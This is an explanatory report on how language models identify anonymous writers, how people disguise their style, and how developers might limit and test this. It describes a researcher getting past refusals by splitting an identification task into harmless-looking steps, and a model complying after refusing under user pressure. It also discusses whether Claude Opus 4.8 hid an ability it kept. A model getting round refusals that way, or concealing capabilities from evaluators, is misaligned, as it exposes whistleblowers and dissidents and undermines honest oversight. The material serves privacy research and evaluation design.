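A writer who wants to avoid recognition can imitate someone else or try to write differently from usual, for example with shorter sentences and plainer words. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt tested both in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), the first study to try such methods on real texts. Their volunteers weren't professional writers, knew nothing about stylometry and spent little time on the task. Even so, when they tried to write differently, the classifiers of the day did no better than random guessing. When they imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy, the classifiers attributed their writing to him up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier.

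A whistleblower who imitates a colleague's style may get the colleague fired. Imitation is also easy to overdo. When Jamie Starbuck imitated his wife's writing, he used too many semicolons.

A third method is to translate the text into another language and back, so that the translation software chooses the wording. Brennan and colleagues found this ineffective, but translation has improved since. *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which translating a text into German and back made a standard classifier attribute it to the wrong author. However, translation software sometimes leaves short sentences and misspellings unchanged, and an unusual misspelling can be a strong clue to who wrote the text.

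The newest method is to ask a language model to rewrite the text. Wang found that simply telling the model to write differently reduced the accuracy of authorship attribution programs to near chance while keeping the meaning. Adding a persona to adopt or a sample of prose to copy often made the disguise worse.

### One sentence before and after

Here is the first sentence of the message about curlews:

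> Hiya, I've analysed three seasons of nest data from colour-ringed curlews and my supervisor wants random slopes in the model.

A language model might turn it into this (the rewrite is also invented):

> I have nest data on individually marked curlews from three breeding seasons, and my adviser wants me to add random slopes to the model.

| Cue in the original | After rewriting |
|---|---|
| *Hiya* | Gone |
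| British spelling in *analysed* and *colour* | Gone |
| *Ringed*, the British term | Gone |
| *Supervisor* | Now *adviser*, which points towards an American university |
| The writer is a research student | Stays |
| Marked curlews, nests, three seasons | Stays |
| Random slopes | Stays |

A stranger can no longer tell that the writer is British and may guess wrongly. But anyone who knows which student studies curlew nests will recognise the writer as easily as before.

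The student could go further and write "marked animals" instead of "marked curlews", and the explanation of random slopes would be just as good. But replacing "three seasons" with "several years" would be a mistake, because a good answer should warn that three seasons may be too few. People asking for help often don't know which facts the reader needs, so they can't tell which ones are safe to change.

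### Why content gives writers away

Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving the content and meaning. It rewrote each text twice. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors. These are the percentages they got right, averaged over the two rewrites:

| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
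|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting prevented about three in five of Opus 5.5's correct identifications for the private reviews, but only about one in ten for the papers. A rewrite that preserves a paper's meaning also preserves its research question, methods and references to the authors' earlier work. Opus 5.5 can often name a co-author from the title and abstract alone, so many papers would remain easy to attribute even if their style were perfectly disguised.

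It is less clear why the private reviews benefited so much more than the published ones. Only six people wrote the private reviews, and they may happen to have unusually recognisable styles.

Rewriting helped well-known writers the least. Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of an average of 27.5 after the stories were rewritten. The table probably understates the current risk, because the researchers didn't test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which named far more authors from the originals.

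Wang's near-chance results don't contradict these findings. In part of Wang's study, all the authors had written about the same topics, so the attribution programs had to rely mainly on style. Rewriting can therefore work well against a program that compares style but fail against a model that can link people to the topics they write about.

A lawsuit that Wang describes shows how the two kinds of cue can combine. An anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor accused the games company Machine Zone of a scandal, saying that its chief executive had announced a $250 million investment in July 2014 and never mentioned it again. Machine Zone sued and tried to make Glassdoor identify the reviewer. A trial court agreed, but an appeal court reversed the decision.

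Wang points out that the company could have compared the review with its employees' reports and emails. One stylistic clue was a missing *of* in the phrase "a total value 3 billion dollars". A language model would probably have restored the missing word without being asked, but it would have kept the claim about the announcement, which suggests the writer was working at the company at the time.

### Using one model to test another's rewrite

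A writer can remove more clues by finding out which ones a model is using. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, built a system that does this automatically:

1. One model, the attacker, reads the text and tries to infer chosen traits, such as the writer's age, sex and location.
2. A second model receives the text and the attacker's guesses, and removes or generalises the passages that led to them.
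3. The attacker reads only the new version and tries again. The process stops when it can't infer any of the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In one comment, the writer mentions walking over to see the "left shark" after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so it places the writer there. Ordinary anonymisation software would miss this clue because it looks for names, places and numbers, and the comment contains none. An attacking model can infer the location from the phrase, and a second model can then remove the clue.

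In one example, a writer mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. Masking either number removes half the clues to the writer's age, but the age can still be inferred from the other. This is why the researchers test whether a trait can still be inferred instead of counting the words removed.

Over three rounds, the attacker's accuracy fell substantially, from 66.3% to 45.3%, but the attacker still got nearly half the traits right. In a study, 50 people consistently preferred the models' versions to those of other anonymisers. Those anonymisers were fairly easy to beat, since commercial tools often replace words with asterisks or labels. The method has to remove facts to work, so it inevitably loses some meaning. The researchers left out purely stylistic disguise.

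SALA, the system that Zhang and Zhang built to identify journalists, applies a similar idea to style. After analysing an article, it lists the features that point to the author, such as sentence length or favourite technical terms, and turns the list into instructions for rewriting. The researchers compared this with a plain paraphrase:

| Version of the article | Recognising one particular journalist (F1 score) | True author among the first three guesses |
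|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.76 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.56 | 1.2% |

Plain paraphrasing did little to protect a journalist the attacker already suspected, probably because it kept much of the sentence structure. The guided rewrite brought the attacker's score close to chance. Zhang and Zhang compared embeddings of the original and rewritten text to check that the rewrite kept most of the meaning, but they don't report the similarity scores.

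The same system found the telltale features and then tested whether removing them had worked. The test is therefore easier than a real case, in which the writer doesn't know what the investigator will measure. A model that reads the whole article might recognise the author from something SALA's 12 features don't capture. Staab and colleagues' attacker has the same limitation.

### Undoing a disguise

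An investigator could also use a model to restore the writer's style. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (Nguyen, Hu and Le, 2025) tested this with four models on US presidents' speeches, posts from the question-and-answer site Quora, and essays by ordinary people. One model disguised a text, another tried to imitate the original author, and a third judged who wrote it.

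The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, was right 89% of the time in a separate test of authorship verification alone. When the only samples it had of the author's writing were disguised, its accuracy fell to between 51% and 76%, depending on the kind of text and the model that disguised it.

The researchers then alternated imitation and disguise for five cycles. Each imitation restored some of the author's style, and the next disguise removed it. Disguise had the stronger effect overall, and imitation became less effective with each cycle, especially for the Quora posts and essays. The models imitated authors better when given details about them, such as a name or field of study. This helped particularly with the presidents, so famous people are easier to imitate as well as to recognise.

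Repeated rewriting damaged the texts. Speeches about war, jobs and health became more generic and repetitive. After the second cycle, the AI detector GPTZero generally classified the Quora posts and essays as machine-written. No human readers judged the results, so the study doesn't show how soon a person would notice the damage. Most writers would disguise a text only once, so the damage should be much smaller.

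### People's own rewrites

In the *Beyond PII* survey, Wang and colleagues also asked their 240 participants to rewrite each comment so that a model could no longer infer the trait the original revealed. Participants knew which trait to hide, but only 28% of their rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced words with placeholders and 12% when it used more general terms. Both Rescriber figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to remove.

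The researchers classified the methods that participants had used in 124 of the rewrites. Some rewrites combined several:

| Method | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

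The success rates are higher than 28% because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. The rates are useful for comparing methods but don't predict how often each would work. The 71% rate for ambiguity is based on only about 14 rewrites.

Paraphrasing was the most popular method but the least successful. One participant changed a remark about driving people around to one about giving them rides, but the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Another hid an MBA by calling it "my degree".

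People sometimes removed clues better than ChatGPT did. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model could still infer Munich from the monarch and the halls. A participant instead wrote about a local ghost story and an executed man, and left out the word "ornate", and the model could no longer infer the city.

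In an automatic comparison, rewrites nearly always scored above 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to their originals. Successful rewrites scored slightly lower than failed ones, so hiding a trait usually removed some meaning. But the score doesn't measure whether the lost detail mattered. For example, removing the name of the palace is harmless in a ghost story but not in a request for the palace's opening hours.

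### AI editing that hides traits by accident

Many people have chatbots polish their writing without any thought of anonymity, but the polishing also removes clues to who they are. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 880,000 texts and appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

In one experiment, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research papers written before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or improve its clarity. Across the data sets and models, the edited texts varied 21% to 50% less in writing complexity than the originals. The meaning seemed to survive, since 87% of the similarity scores between originals and edited versions were above 0.95.

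A rewrite can lose details even when it keeps the overall meaning. In one story, a character was tied to a wooden chair with leather straps around the wrists. When GPT-3.5 made the passage more concise, it kept the straps and the chair but dropped the leather, the wood and the wrists.

The researchers also used texts by people whose traits they knew, including personality, political leaning and empathy. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), they could determine these traits less accurately after AI had edited the texts. *Secret Keepers* (2024), an earlier study of the same question, found only a slight decrease in accuracy. Ordinary editing is therefore weak protection against profiling.

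AI editing may lead a model to guess wrongly about a writer rather than make no guess. Sourati and colleagues found that AI editing strengthens patterns typical of dominant groups and suppresses others. If a writer from a minority group polishes a message this way, a model might mistake them for a member of the majority.

The study's evidence about writing in general is weaker. Variation in writing complexity fell on Reddit, in local news and in research abstracts after ChatGPT's release, but the abstracts had already been growing more alike. In the news articles, the estimated amount of AI writing did not significantly predict later changes in variation.

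### What a disguise costs

The most obvious drawback of automated rewriting is that it can weaken the writer's voice. A whistleblower reporting fraud may not mind sounding like everyone else, but people read a novelist or a columnist partly for their voice. Editing by hand preserves more of it. A human editor can use SALA's suggestions as advice, and a writer can read the guesses of Staab and colleagues' attacker to decide what to change. This might help people do better than the 28% in *Beyond PII*, whose participants knew which trait to hide but had to find the revealing words themselves.

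A rewriting service also receives the original text, often from a logged-in account. If the company stores it, a leak or a court order could connect the writer to the text they wanted to disguise. Running a model on the writer's computer avoids this problem, unless the computer belongs to an employer they are reporting. Small models may be good enough. In Wang's dissertation, open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters consistently disguised texts better than much larger commercial ones. However, the dissertation tested them against conventional attribution programs rather than a model like Fable 5.2.

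Finally, a rewritten text may look machine-written. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 on documents in which a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written, rewritten or polished the prose. Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written in 81% of the documents, although some were only lightly edited. Detection can make a genuine complaint look fake, or get a reviewer into trouble at a journal that bans chatbots, even though it doesn't reveal the author.

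A machine-like style stands out less when many other people write the same way. The detector Pangram labelled about half of the recent journal reviews in the study as AI-written, so one more would attract little attention. In a small support forum where everybody else writes in their own words, a polished post might stand out.

### Deleting old posts

Deleting old posts doesn't help against models that are already trained. Training stores information about a writer in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and deleting a web page doesn't change them. Fable 5.2's main training data ends in June 2026, so someone who deletes ten years of Reddit comments that December remains just as recognisable to it.

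Deleting posts can still make a writer harder to find through a web search, and it leaves an investigator fewer samples to compare. It may also keep the posts out of future training data, unless someone has already copied them.

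## What can developers do, and how should models be tested?

Writers can disguise a text or delete old posts, but only developers can change the model. A developer can have the model refuse to name authors, train it to keep inferred traits out of its answers, or rewrite the user's message before it reaches the model. The developer can also show users what the model has inferred, or store less of what they write. Refusals have the clearest measured effect. They make it harder to get a name from a particular product, but also harder for outsiders to find out what the model can do.

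### Refusing to name authors

Developers can train a model to decline when someone asks who wrote a text, or add a filter that blocks the request. Current models seldom decline when used through the API. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, each for under 2% of documents. Fable 5.2 also gave some answers that named nobody, mostly citing a lack of evidence. Counting these answers and its refusals together, it gave no name for 6.9% of documents.

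The same model refused far more often in Claude Code. The researchers gave Fable 5.2 500 journal reviews and 500 Reddit comments through both routes, using two prompts. The short prompt simply asked who wrote the text. The long prompt, which they also used in their main tests, asked for evidence and a best guess even if the model was unsure. These are the results out of 500:

| Texts | Prompt | Route | Named someone | Named the right person | Refused | Said it couldn't tell |
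|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Short | API | 294 | 128 | 22 | 168 |
| Reviews | Short | Claude Code | 64 | 47 | 205 | 218 |
| Reviews | Long | API | 442 | 134 | 14 | 28 |
| Reviews | Long | Claude Code | 184 | 97 | 268 | 32 |
| Reddit | Short | API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| Reddit | Short | Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |
| Reddit | Long | API | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |
| Reddit | Long | Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |

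With the short prompt, Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit user 157 times through the API but 22 times through Claude Code. The model and the texts were the same, so most of the difference must come from how often it answered. It is unclear why it answered less often through Claude Code, because the researchers had replaced Claude Code's system prompt with their own, turned off its tools and removed the account's email address.

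Refusals prevented wrong answers as well as right ones. With the long prompt, switching from the API to Claude Code cut the number of wrong names for reviews from 308 to 87 and the number of right names from 134 to 97. Claude Code exposed fewer reviewers, but 53% of the names it gave were right, compared with 30% through the API.

When Fable 5.2 refused, it usually cited the risk of naming the wrong person. In Claude Code with the short prompt, 422 of its 443 refusals for Reddit comments included this reason, and only six mentioned privacy. A rule based on that risk would weaken as models became more accurate, even though a correct name can harm a whistleblower more than a wrong one.

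Users can also get around refusals. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes how a researcher named Li split the work of identifying scientists from Anthropic's published interviews into steps that each looked harmless, and recovered 6 identities from 24 interviews. The paper's own agent didn't need the task split this way, although it refused or abstained for 22 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify. Persistence may also work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a few test conversations about influence operations in which the model refused at first but complied under pressure.

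A broad rule would also block harmless requests, such as a reader asking who wrote a poem. And refusing to name someone doesn't stop a model from treating them differently, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with well-known people in AI.

### Keeping inferred traits out of answers

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever it infers about the user. For example, they could reward the model for recommending the same figure in both versions of the Seattle salary question.

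Some evidence suggests that training can make models more cautious about guessing traits. GPT-5 almost always declined to guess who had written a neutral question, and Panda and colleagues attribute such caution more to training choices than to model size. But they measured how models respond when asked for a guess, and a model can learn to stop stating its guesses while still using them.

Simpler fixes, such as telling the model to disregard the user's characteristics or altering its activations, have had mixed results.

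Training can also remove differences between answers that should remain. For example, a user's age should change the answer to a question about a dose of medicine. Developers have to decide which differences are legitimate before they can train the model to avoid the others.

### Neutralising the user's wording

A second model could restate each message in plain English before the main model reads it. The message about curlews might become:

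> I have three seasons of nest data from marked curlews. What is the difference between random slopes and random intercepts in a statistical model? Please keep the answer short, as I have an oral examination in two weeks.

The main model would no longer see the greeting, the British spelling or the non-native grammar. If any of these affected its answer, the effect should disappear. Clues in the content would remain, though. In the salary tests, the topic of earlier conversations mattered far more than the user's demographic group. Restyling also did little to stop the system built by Pham and colleagues from matching prompts to users.

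If the rewriting model misreads a dialect, the main model gets a fluent version of the wrong question and can't detect the error. Even careful translators can change the meaning, as may have happened with the weight-loss question in African American Vernacular English. Political wording is harder still, because people disagree about which terms are neutral. For example, replacing *illegal immigrants* with *undocumented migrants* would favor one side.

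Neutralising a user's writing style also does more harm on some tasks than on others. It matters little for a factual question, but a user who wants a letter in their own voice would get one that doesn't sound like them. In the test by Arefin and Hammad, judges preferred Claude's imitations far less often when Claude worked from neutralised tweets.

### Showing users the inferred profile

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard next to the chat that showed what the model appeared to infer about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let users change it. A display like this can expose hidden mistakes, as it did for the man who received suggestions for dresses.

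However, the display shows what a probe reads, which may differ from what the model uses. In the small trial with volunteers, a fixed guess would probably have been more accurate than the probe's readings. Correcting a label also may not remove its effects if the same information affects the answer in other ways. The display could also let someone nearby see a guess about the user's religion, and a company that stored the guess would create a new sensitive record.

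A simpler method is to have the model state the assumption that shaped its answer, such as that the user rents in Britain or is new to the subject, so that the user can correct it. But models don't reliably identify or report what influenced their answers, as Kantharuban and colleagues' tests of neighbourhood recommendations showed. A more reliable check would be to generate a second answer without the assumption and show the user what changed.

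### Storing less

A company can delete conversations sooner, keep them apart from account details, or decline to publish them. These steps limit what a leak can expose. They also limit later identification, since a system like the one Pham and colleagues built needs a user's earlier conversations to match against. But the company has less evidence when it investigates abuse, and users lose features that depend on saved history.

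Removing names protects people much less than deleting the text does, as Anthropic's published interviews with scientists showed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* notes that earlier research on structured data, such as film ratings, found that the only generally effective defence was not to release the data. The paper suggests that ordinary text needs similar caution.

Storing less data doesn't affect what a model infers during a conversation or what it learned from public posts in training. Someone who posts on Reddit every day would be just as recognisable to a chatbot that kept no logs.

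### Did Claude Opus 4.8 lose the ability or hide it?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. Users soon reported that it refused more often and failed to name people whom Opus 4.7 had named. They disagreed about whether the new model had lost this ability or still had it but had stopped showing it. One user hoped that Anthropic wasn't training its models to pretend not to know whom they were talking to.

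The best evidence that Opus 4.8 lost some of its ability to identify authors is that it never named Stevens, even when it agreed to guess. Another user found a similar decline on a small set of samples, using Piper's prompt. The decline can't have been general, since Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all its capability tests, but training can weaken a skill that nobody is measuring.

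Other reports suggest that Opus 4.8 kept at least some of the ability. The writer missing from its first 20 guesses said that it had previously recognised them from 500 words of a different, unpublished piece with the most obvious clues removed. Opus 5.5, released four months later, named the reviewer for nearly half of the ICML reviews. This shows that any loss didn't last, though it doesn't prove that Opus 4.8 could have done the same.

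Chance may also have played a part, since most users tried only a few texts. A model that names someone in 30% of attempts will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and ten times in a row about 3% of the time. A partial loss combined with more frequent refusals would fit all the reports, but the reports are too few and too informal to establish how much each contributed.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model can't identify an author or has learned not to name them, because both can produce the same answer. A wrong name doesn't settle it either, since it could be a mistake or a way of avoiding the right one. Anthropic can look inside the model and has a "helpful only" version from training that lacks the safeguards. Outsiders have only the finished product, which may change. Anthropic says it often changes its system prompts, and that its extra safeguards depend on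 the model, tool or app.

Outsiders can still look for hidden ability by trying different prompts, routes and levels of reasoning effort. They can also ask the model to pick the author from ten similar writers. If it picks the right one much more than 10% of the time, it has some relevant information, even if it refuses to name anyone without a list. With open-weight models, they can test the base model, which hasn't yet been trained as a chatbot. One user suggested giving it a blog post followed by the words "Posted by" and seeing which name it predicts. If a model failed all these tests, that would make the ability less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

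The distinction between losing an ability and refusing to use it matters because a hidden ability can come back. Nobody could use Opus 4.8 to unmask a dissident if it had lost the ability, but if it only refuses, the protection is useful but limited. An official who pastes in an anonymous pamphlet may get no name, while a more persistent one may find another way to get it or wait for the next model. Refusals can also make a risk estimate much too low. A test of Fable 5.2 on the 500 Reddit comments with the short prompt in Claude Code would have found about a seventh of the correct names that the API produced.

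### What system cards measure

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. The Opus 4.8 card's table of contents lists no tests for naming authors or inferring users' traits. The closest tests cover tracking and surveillance. In one, a simulated user asked for a program that would infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity. Opus 4.8 declined, and declined again when the user relabelled the project as marketing. It offered instead to help group people by their stated interests.

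This shows that the model can refuse to build a profiling tool, but not what it infers about its own users or whether it would name the author of a pasted text.

General refusal rates wouldn't have shown the change that users noticed. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 wrongly refused 0.36% of harmless requests through the API, compared with 0.31% for Opus 4.7, a difference within the margin of error. A large change in one kind of request can disappear in an average over 16 policy areas, especially if the test includes no requests to identify who wrote something.

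The card reports results separately for the API and for the claude.ai website, where Anthropic's system prompt applies. Opus 4.8 gave a harmless response to 97.98% of harmful requests through the API and 99.17% on the website. Anthropic reports a difference in the same direction for Claude Opus 5. Tests of author identification should also report API and website results separately, since the gap between the two was far larger for Fable 5.2.

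### The conditions of a sound test

Tests must use texts that the model can't have seen in training. Desai and colleagues meet this condition best, with private reviews and public texts that appeared after the release of Opus 5.5. Choosing texts newer than a model's stated training cutoff is not enough, because the cutoff usually covers only the main stage of training, and later stages may add newer text. Of Desai and colleagues' public texts, 28% appeared before the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 23% before the release of Gemini 4 Argon, so those models could have seen them. The ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella collected were also private. GPT-4 may have seen in training the exam essays from which it identified writers' native languages.

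Tests must keep account details out of the model's context. Desai and colleagues did this except in a few tests that they ran through Claude Code to save money. They thought knowing the account holder was unlikely to help the model in those tests.

Tests should include some questions with no right answer, so that they can reward a model for abstaining. All 212 questions used by Panda and colleagues are of this kind, or close to it. They measure the response rate, which is the share of questions for which the model assigns a trait, and the ideal is zero. Pham and colleagues included users who had no earlier conversations to match. In the main test of author identification, by contrast, models were told to guess even when unsure, which is a good way to measure ability but not restraint.

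A scoring rule can reward both accuracy and restraint:

score = right answers − k × wrong answers

If a right name scores 1 point, a wrong name loses k points, and abstaining scores zero, a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). For k = 4, that threshold is 80%. If models answered only when their stated confidence was at least 25%, then on 1,000 of the public texts Fable 5.2 would give about 217 right names and 33 wrong ones, for a score of 85. Gemini 4 Argon would give about 140 right and 127 wrong, for a score of −368. If Fable 5.2 named someone for every text, it would score about −2,650.

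The same test can check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Desai and colleagues did this for author names and Lee for the three exam answers, with very different results, so developers can't assume that a model's calibration on one task will hold on another. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* argues that its false positive rates should hold for ordinary accounts even if its recall doesn't, because a well-calibrated system shouldn't make more wrong guesses about them. But the system was calibrated on people who had linked their accounts or on histories that the researchers had split, so this claim needs testing too.

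Separating style from content is harder. LambdaG hides content words, and Wegmann and colleagues compared texts from the same conversation, but both used methods much weaker than today's best models. Desai and colleagues compared full texts with topics alone and with paraphrases. Those comparisons limit how much topic or wording can explain, but they don't fully separate style from content. A stricter test could have 100 people describe the same news story, then have a model match each description to the writer's earlier work on other subjects.

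Tests should also report results by group. Zaman and Garimella did this for traits, which is how they discovered that Llama so often mistook women for men. For author identification, the existing breakdowns cover fame and activity but not dialect or command of English. Averaging by person rather than by text also matters, since it lowers Fable 5.2's score on Reddit from 31% to 24%.

Finally, the test should use real chat messages. Zaman and Garimella, Cögendez and colleagues, and Pham and colleagues all used them to study traits or links between conversations, but not to study whether a model can name the writer.

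A single study could meet all these conditions. Researchers could recruit 500 chatbot users, 250 who have published a lot and 250 who have published nothing, and get their consent to use new messages from their everyday chats. They would ask a model to name each writer, through both the API and the ordinary app. In separate conversations, the model would answer the original messages, and the researchers would run matched-pair tests to see whether its answers change with cues to the writer's identity. The computing would be affordable, since Desai and colleagues estimate that their author identification tests cost about $2,700, excluding some runs. Even if the model never confidently misnamed any of the 250 unpublished writers, the true rate of such false accusations could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.
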